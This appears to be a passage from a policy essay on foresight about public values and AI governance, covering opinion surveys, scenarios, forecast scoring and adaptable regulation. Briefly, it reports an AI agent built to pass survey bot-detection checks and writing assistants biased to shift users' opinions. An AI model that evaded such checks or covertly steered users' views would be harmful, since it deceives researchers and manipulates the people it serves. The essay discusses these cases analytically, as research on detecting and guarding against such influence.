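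This is stronger evidence than any of the three philosophical methods has, but it does not yet prove foresight. The polls already existed, and people now judging which arguments fit a position may be influenced by knowing which side won. Few of the issues arose from a new technology. Researchers could test for foresight by asking the public to rate the arguments for and against a technology before its release, then publishing a forecast and seeing whether it proves right.

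### The reply from moral imagination

Proponents of the philosophers' methods would object to scoring them on predictive accuracy. Swierstra, Stemerding and Boenink accept that the future is impossible to predict, and offer scenarios to stretch people's moral imagination instead. They say the scenarios help policymakers prepare for a controversy rather than be surprised by it, as policymakers in Europe were by the one over Monsanto's modified crops. In their view, scenarios also let citizens judge a technology as part of the society it will help to create, and give people practice in living with moral change.

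The first benefit is a form of preparation, so it depends partly on how accurate the scenarios are. The other two do not, but researchers can test whether scenarios have those effects on their readers.

The closest thing to a test of whether these methods work is a pilot by the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British research body. In 2024, Stone and McCully reported in *An update to our ethical lens for horizon scanning and foresight project* that policymakers had adapted very few academic methods of ethical foresight, and the Council began to develop its own. The Council's *Ethical foresight in action* (2024) describes the pilot, which involved 12 attendees at a conference in Dubai. Half discussed a short, factual scenario. The other half received the same information as a detailed timeline, with quotations from the people affected.

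The second group explored more viewpoints and proposed a wider range of policies. Its members said the quotations made it easier to empathise with the people concerned. But the groups were tiny, and the organisers who judged the discussions knew which scenario each group had read. The organisers also found that the longer scenarios were hard to absorb in an ordinary workshop and might steer the discussion. One participant felt that the scenario had left little more to say.

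## What does the record imply for anticipatory AI governance?

Anticipatory governance prepares for several ways a technology could develop and adjusts policy as evidence arrives. It relies less on accurate foresight than a plan built on a single prediction does, and the record suggests that foresight about values is not reliable enough for much more. Several governments and research centres are now running foresight exercises on AI, and these have much the same strengths and gaps as the older ones.

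### What current exercises say about values

Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center has continued the expert canvassings it used to run with Pew. For *Being Human in 2035* (2025), it asked experts how AI would change twelve human traits over ten years, and 301 replied. More of them expected harm than improvement on nine traits, but more expected improvement on curiosity, decision-making and creativity (*Experts' views on being human in 2035*, 2025). In July 2025 the centre asked 1,005 American adults about the same traits, and they expected more harm than good on all twelve (*Americans Expect AI to Harm Many Essential Human Abilities by 2035*, 2025).

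| Trait | Experts: mostly harm / mostly improvement | Public: mostly harm / mostly improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Social and emotional intelligence | 50% / 14% | 55% / 9% |
| Thinking deeply about complex subjects | 50% / 21% | 53% / 14% |
| Empathy and moral judgement | 45% / 12% | 49% / 8% |
| Ability to act independently | 44% / 29% | 49% / 11% |
| Identity and purpose | 39% / 18% | 42% / 9% |

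These forecasts give a direction, which much of the earlier record lacks, but they will be hard to score in 2035. For example, 48 per cent of the experts expected mostly harm to people's trust in shared values and norms, but the centre did not name a survey that would show whether they were right. Most of the traits are also abilities, not values. An expert who expects people to become less empathetic has not said whether those people will value empathy less. If Inglehart is right that people value most what is scarce, they might value it more. One question did mention what people value, and half the experts answered that AI would change the essence of being human about equally for better and worse, which fits nearly any outcome.

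The next canvassing led to the report *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (2026). According to the centre's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* (2026), it invited more than 4,000 experts and 386 took part. The question that brought them nearest to forecasting an attitude was whether most people would be satisfied with AI's influence over their lives. Thirty-one per cent expected more satisfaction than dissatisfaction, 32 per cent the opposite and 33 per cent equal amounts, so as a group they made no forecast. The centre also asked what share of people would master eight kinds of resilience, including "ethical imagination and moral courage". The answers would have been the closest thing to quantified forecasts, but the centre left them out of the report because the experts' essays had not addressed the same topics.

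The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a group of experts on AI futures. The OECD's *Assessing potential future artificial intelligence risks, benefits and policy imperatives* (2024) presents ten priority benefits, ten risks and ten policy priorities. The group's longer lists had 21 benefits, 38 risks and 66 policy options, according to a meeting summary (OECD, 2024). With 38 risks listed, a match or two with later conflicts would be weak evidence of foresight.

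The OECD's *Framework for Anticipatory Governance of Emerging Technologies* (2024) is a guide for governments. Its five elements are guiding values, strategic intelligence (which includes foresight), public engagement, agile regulation and international cooperation. The OECD advises governments to start from values that liberal democracies share, then to work out through public deliberation what those values require of each technology. This leaves room to reinterpret the values, but none of the listed actions is to check whether the values themselves are changing. The OECD has since used the framework for toolkits on neurotechnology and health, according to its page *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies*.

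The British government has gone furthest in treating opinion as something that could turn out in several ways. Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents five futures that differ in how fast AI improves, how secure it is, how widely people use it and what it does to jobs. Each has its own state of opinion:

- In "Slow Burn", AI disappoints, yet public opposition is considerable and populist parties campaign against it.
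- In "Open Frontier", people love, hate and fear different applications at once.
- In "Augmented Growth", trust is fairly high because public services have improved.
- In "Transformation Economy", opinion splits between winners and the unemployed, and AI becomes the decisive political issue.
- In "Take-Off", there are mass protests, many young people prefer AI companions to human friends, and some people argue for AI rights.

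The office does not say how likely its scenarios are. It concedes that it chose a "techno-political framing" and that trust could be one of the most important influences on adoption. When it built its first set of scenarios in 2023, it checked which combinations of its main uncertainties were plausible and kept 13 of 32. Public opinion was not one of those uncertainties, so the check did not cover it. This may be why the office explains the high trust in "Augmented Growth" but not the opposition in "Slow Burn", where few people lose their jobs.

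| Exercise | Issue identification | Directional forecast | Quantified forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon, 2025 | Broad | Twelve traits, with no measure attached | None |
| Elon, 2026 | Broad | Evenly split on satisfaction | Asked for, but not published |
| OECD expert group, 2024 | Very broad | None | None |
| OECD framework, 2024 | Names values as guides | None | None |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | Broad | A different one in each scenario | None |

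### What people think now, and how fast AI has moved

American opinion of AI is mostly negative. In an AP-NORC poll from October 2026, 64 per cent of US adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 per cent said too slowly. Pew's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63 per cent for "too quickly" in February. In November, Our World in Data compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in every one. Small differences between polls mean little, however. YouGov (2026) found 71 per cent for "too fast" in early May. About three weeks later, a similar question found majorities of 71 per cent among Democrats, 66 per cent among Republicans and 59 per cent among independents, which implies a lower total.

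Even so, more people are using AI. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows that the share of Americans who never used it in everyday life fell from 51 to 38 per cent between April and November 2025. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that heavy users were less negative than non-users on one of its questions, but more of them still answered negatively (34 per cent) than positively (23 per cent). These figures don't show whether using AI improves people's opinion of it or people who like AI use it more.

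Young adults are the most negative group. Annenberg found that 53 per cent of people under 30 were negative, compared with 32 per cent of those 65 and over. If everyone kept their present view, generational replacement would raise the negative share by roughly 3.5 points a decade (21 points over six decades).

Forecasts of what AI can do have mostly been too cautious. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them. Superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) and the general public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 per cent by September. His review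 covers a short period and mostly things that are easy to count, such as test scores and revenue, so it shows little about how well anyone foresaw social effects.

Scenarios also go out of date quickly. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four courses for AI, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It assigns them no probabilities and uses information up to October 2025. At that time, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that the best models could complete software tasks that take a person about two hours, with a 50% success rate. The Government Office for Science puts the figure at 12 hours for February 2026, the month the paper came out. By then, progress could no longer stall at the October level. A government that ties a policy to a forecast date for some capability therefore risks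 acting too late, and it would do better to tie the policy to the capability's arrival.

### Lists as checklists, and who should write them

Foresight has been best at identifying issues, so governments should use its lists of issues as checklists. If Congress had checked which law covered each concern on the Office of Technology Assessment's 1981 list, it would have found gaps in the law on electronic mail, computer matching and vehicle records. It closed those gaps in 1986, 1988 and 1994 respectively.

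The same exercise would not have revealed that people would become resigned about privacy, because it listed threats but not reactions. A better checklist would cover, for each conflict, what the government would do if people objected, got used to the change, gave up, or felt pressured by one another to accept it. AI companions are a good subject to try it on, because the Elon centre reports that some users have come to rely on AI tools and prefer dealing with them to dealing with people.

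| Reaction to AI companions | Precedent | What a government could prepare |
|---|---|---|
| People object | Age limits for social media | Evidence on harm to children, and age checks that work |
| People get used to them | Online dating | Rules on what companies may do with intimate data |
| People give up | Privacy | Protections that do not depend on each user's consent |
| People feel pressed into it | TikTok among students | Measures for whole schools or age groups |

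Four reactions to each of 38 risks make 152 cases. Working through them all would take a long time, so somebody has to choose which to examine, and that choice is a judgement about values.

For this reason, a varied group of people should write the lists and choose from them. Nothing in the record shows that wider panels forecast more accurately, and the gap between Elon's experts and the public does not show who is right. But the experts expected AI to improve curiosity and decision-making, while the public expected harm, so a panel of experts alone would probably have given those worries less space. Of the 2026 respondents who said where they lived, 62 per cent were in North America. The British office's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* describes how it consulted the public about its first set of scenarios. The OECD warns that vocal vested interests can dominate such consultations. Organisers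 can reduce that risk by choosing lay members at random, and they should also publish the spread of answers and the reasons for them.

### Asking the same questions every year

A government can learn early that attitudes are changing if someone asks the same question at regular intervals. No pollster did this with the 1986 questions on genetic engineering, but good series exist for AI. Pew has asked about concern and excitement since 2021, and Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) repeated its 2025 questions on how much people know about AI and how much they trust it.

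Answers to general questions of this kind can stay level while something important changes, as they did for privacy. Three more questions would help. The first would ask about control. Pew has already found that more than half of Americans feel they have little or no control over whether AI is used in their lives. The second would ask about norms, such as whether respondents think their friends would disapprove of an AI companion. The third would ask what people would give up for a value, which is how Rescher thought one could tell that somebody held it. Palmås and colleagues add that surveys can identify the moral qualities that affect whether people accept a technology, such as dishonesty, unnaturalness or a loss of accountability. Tracking these might show pollsters why opinion was moving as well as how far.

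AI also threatens the surveys themselves. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that answered online surveys and passed 99.8 per cent of the checks meant to catch careless or automated respondents. Panels that anyone can join are the most exposed. Pew recruits its panel by randomly sampling home addresses, which makes it much harder for fake people to get in, though a real member could still let a chatbot fill in the answers.

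Some researchers track values in writing instead. *Value Change and Technological Design* (van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) recommends ValueMonitor, a tool that traces values in texts about a technology even where the writers do not name them. It could detect concerns that pollsters had not thought to ask about. But as AI produces more text, it will increasingly measure how models write.

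### One forecast worked through

Suppose a regulator requires public bodies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. In December 2026, its foresight team wants a forecast that could trigger a review of the rule.

Pew asks American adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The forecast is for the share who choose "more concerned than excited", which was 52 per cent in June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026). The survey had 3,488 respondents and a margin of error of 1.8 points.

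Pew's readings are 37 per cent in November 2021, 38 in December 2022, 52 in August 2023, 51 in August 2024, 50 in June 2025 and 52 in June 2026. A straight line through all six gives 58 per cent for June 2027, while a line through the last four gives 51. The team must fix the baseline now, because an analyst who picked it after the event could choose one that made their forecast look good or bad. It chooses "no change", or 52 per cent. Four of the five changes between readings were within three points, so the team uses 49 to 55 as the baseline's 80 per cent range.

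The team forecasts a small rise to 54 per cent, with an 80 per cent range of 50 to 58, because Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found views worsening in March and because the team expects more news of job losses.

The forecast question resolves to the first reading that Pew takes between 1 June and 31 August 2027, and the team settles it on 31 December 2027. If Pew drops or rewords its survey question, the forecast is void. Even this series is not perfectly uniform, since Pew ran its panel entirely online until June 2024 and has since interviewed some members by telephone.

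The team uses the interval score, which is the width of the range plus ten points for every percentage point by which the true figure falls outside it. Lower scores are better. The multiplier of ten suits an 80 per cent range. Raising the upper end by one percentage point always adds one point to the score, and removes ten if the true figure lies beyond it, so it is worth doing only if the chance of such a result is above one in ten. The same holds for the lower end, so a forecaster does best by leaving exactly a 10 per cent chance on each side, as an 80 per cent range should.

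A poll reading five or more points away from 52 triggers a review of the disclosure rule. Chance alone can produce a difference of about 2.5 points between two such polls, so the five-point threshold is well above that.

| Reading in 2027 | Team's score (50–58) | Baseline's score (49–55) | Review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47% | 8 + 30 = 38 | 6 + 20 = 26 | Yes |
| 53% | 8 | 6 | No |
| 57% | 8 | 6 + 20 = 26 | Yes |
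| 62% | 8 + 40 = 48 | 6 + 70 = 76 | Yes |

The team beats the baseline only if concern rises by more than three points. One result would be weak evidence of its skill, so it would need to publish perhaps twenty such forecasts and compare its average accuracy with the baseline's.

The main advantage of a preset trigger is that it prompts a review even if the team is wrong. It can also be tested on past data. A rule adopted after the December 2022 reading of 38 per cent would have triggered a review in August 2023. If that review had reset the reference to 52, no other would have followed. A regulator can manage one review in three and a half years. The reference must stay at 52 until a review resets it, because a trigger that compared each year only with the last would miss a drift of two points a year.

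A trigger based only on concern would also miss people who have become resigned, so the team should add a second trigger that opens a review if the share who feel they have little control rises by five percentage points. It should also set a fixed date by which a review happens anyway.

### Rules and systems that can change

Since some value change will surprise everyone, van der Weij and colleagues recommend designing technology so that people can adjust it. They give the example of wind turbines, which engineers designed for sustainability, before people living nearby complained that the noise harmed their health. Health was an old value, but nobody had thought it relevant to turbines. The researchers want designers to keep monitoring values throughout a product's life, and they propose three strategies:

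- An adaptable design is one that people can alter later, such as software with settings.
- A design with flexibility in use allows people to use it in different ways without altering it, such as a thermostat they can also set by hand.
- A value-robust design remains good enough if people come to rank or interpret the values differently.

To find a value-robust design, the designer scores each option under several sets of values and picks the one with the highest average. For example, a company might compare two ways for a chatbot to remember its users. Storing everything on the company's servers scores 9 if people care most about convenience, 5 if they weigh convenience and privacy equally, and 2 if they care most about privacy, an average of 5.3. Storing memories on the user's own device scores 6, 7 and 8 in the same three cases, an average of 7. The company would choose the second design,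 although the first is better for people who care most about convenience. The result depends on which sets of values the designer thought of, so the method has the same weakness as cross-impact balances.

A company can change an AI model for all its users overnight, but their attachment to the old model can make the change hard to sustain. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025, many users protested that they had lost a companion, and within days the company restored it for paying customers. Collingridge's dilemma therefore applies to chatbots too, although the obstacle to change is users' attachment rather than infrastructure such as roads and factories.

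Laws can set dates for their own review or expiry. Under the EU's AI Act, as passed in 2024, the European Commission must consider each year whether to amend the lists of prohibited and high-risk uses. Such provisions don't guarantee that anyone will act on a change in opinion. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress gave 16 of its new surveillance powers an expiry date at the end of 2005. By then the public had become less willing to trade liberty for security, but in 2006 Congress made 14 of the 16 permanent. It kept renewing the other two and curbed the bulk collection of telephone records only in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden's leaks. It would help if whoever runs a review had to publish the evidence on public attitudes beforehand and give reasons for departing from it.

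### Publishing scores, and a body to do it

Publishing scores for past forecasts would show which foresight exercises deserve attention. Japan has done this for its Delphi surveys, but with a loose standard. Galtung and Inglehart scored their own forecasts, and Todd reviewed a field in which he had made forecasts himself, so an outside scorer would be better. Forecasters who expect a public score may stick to safe statements. Comparing forecasts with a "no change" baseline would partly solve this, because a safe forecast that only matches the baseline would earn no credit. Scenarios should not be scored, because if the British office had to defend "Take-Off" as a prediction, it would probably stop writing scenarios like it.

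In the United States, a revived Office of Technology Assessment could do this work. A 2019 bill from Representative Mark Takano, Senator Thom Tillis and others would have reopened it as the Congressional Office of Technology, but it did not pass. The same year, the National Academy of Public Administration, in a report requested by Congress, advised strengthening the existing agencies and adding a small advisory office. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, had already set up a science and technology team, which published an assessment of generative AI's human and environmental effects in 2025. In 2010, Richard Sclove had proposed a national network of universities, science museums and other institutions that would involve lay people. In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI to summarise the evidence without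 prescribing policy.

The case for a separate office is that it could study slow changes that no committee has asked about. The old office's record weakens that case a little, because it commissioned the 1986 survey but did not repeat it in its remaining nine years. Any survey series it ran would also have ended when Congress closed the office. A new law should therefore explicitly require that survey questions be repeated, and a statistical agency should be responsible for the series. Either kind of body could do the analysis.

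### Is AI different?

These recommendations rest on the record of older technologies, and AI may be too different for that record to apply. One reason is how fast it has spread. The Government Office for Science notes that ChatGPT grew from 100 million to 800 million weekly users more than four times faster than mobile phone subscriptions grew after their first 100 million. The other is that AI talks with its users. Thomas Costello and colleagues (2024) had about 2,200 Americans talk to a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the effect had not faded two months later. Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 British adults and found conversation considerably more persuasive than reading a static message. The techniques that made the models most persuasive also made them less accurate.

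On the other hand, people have often thought the technology of their own day exceptional. The engineer who expected the telephone to unite mankind in brotherhood was also thinking of a machine that carried conversation. Machines that converse existed by the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum's simple program ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. His secretary knew how it worked but still asked him to leave the room while she used it.

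Pew's series offers a partial test of the argument from speed. AI models improved greatly between August 2023 and June 2026, but the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI stayed between 50 and 52 per cent. That share had jumped by 14 points in the eight months after ChatGPT's release, when millions of people first tried such a system. People seem to have responded more to encountering the technology than to its improvement, which fits Dewey's account of how people rethink their values. Another such encounter, for example with AI that takes over a familiar job, could cause another jump.

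Unlike earlier technologies, AI raises the question of whether the technology itself can suffer, and the older record cannot help with that. According to the Sentience Institute, a research group that studies moral concern for animals and machines, about one American in five believed in 2023 that some AI was already sentient, and 38 per cent supported legal rights for sentient AI. A shift in who counts morally would be larger than any that technology assessors have faced. "Take-Off" is the only one of the five British scenarios in which people argue for AI rights, so the subject needs a place on the checklist and its own question, asked repeatedly.

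For most purposes, though, both sides of this argument support monitoring. It matters more if AI is exceptional, because forecasts from past trends are then less reliable, but the record supports it otherwise too. The practical difference is in how often to ask, and once a year may not be enough.

### When AI shapes the opinion that shapes the rules

Rules that adjust to public opinion are only as sound as that opinion, which AI companies could influence. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked about 1,500 people to write on whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. These people tended to argue that side, and a survey afterwards found that their own views had moved towards it. A company that wanted lighter rules could in principle do the same to millions of users, then cite polls in support of them. Foresight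 panels are open to the same influence. In Elon's 2026 canvassing, 26 per cent of the essay writers who described their methods had used a language model, and the centre's researchers asked models to suggest themes.

van de Poel separates two questions that this worry runs together. One is descriptive: why did a value change? The other is normative: is the change for the better? A poll can help with the first but cannot settle the second, since a change in what people value may be moral progress or regress. So a trigger should open a review and should never alter a rule by itself. Some protections, such as the secrecy of the ballot, should stay outside the scheme altogether.

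The reviewers could also look for signs of manipulation. If opinion has changed mainly among heavy users of one company's model, and soon after an update, they should suspect the model. If non-users' opinions have changed too, the cause is probably something else, though a model can also influence non-users through news and friends. Reviewers could then ask a randomly chosen panel to discuss the question without AI and see whether its members end up holding the new view. They could also ask the members whether they would still hold that view if they knew what had caused it.

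A technology's influence on people's views is not by itself a reason to discard them. Ventilators led people to rethink death, and few would now call the result manipulation. Manipulation is a stronger suspicion with AI because the company that can adjust what the model tells people also gains from what they come to believe. So far there is little sign of it in opinion about AI itself, which has stayed negative as use has risen. A regulator would have more reason to worry about narrower questions on which people have no settled view, such as whether a chatbot should remember what a child tells it.
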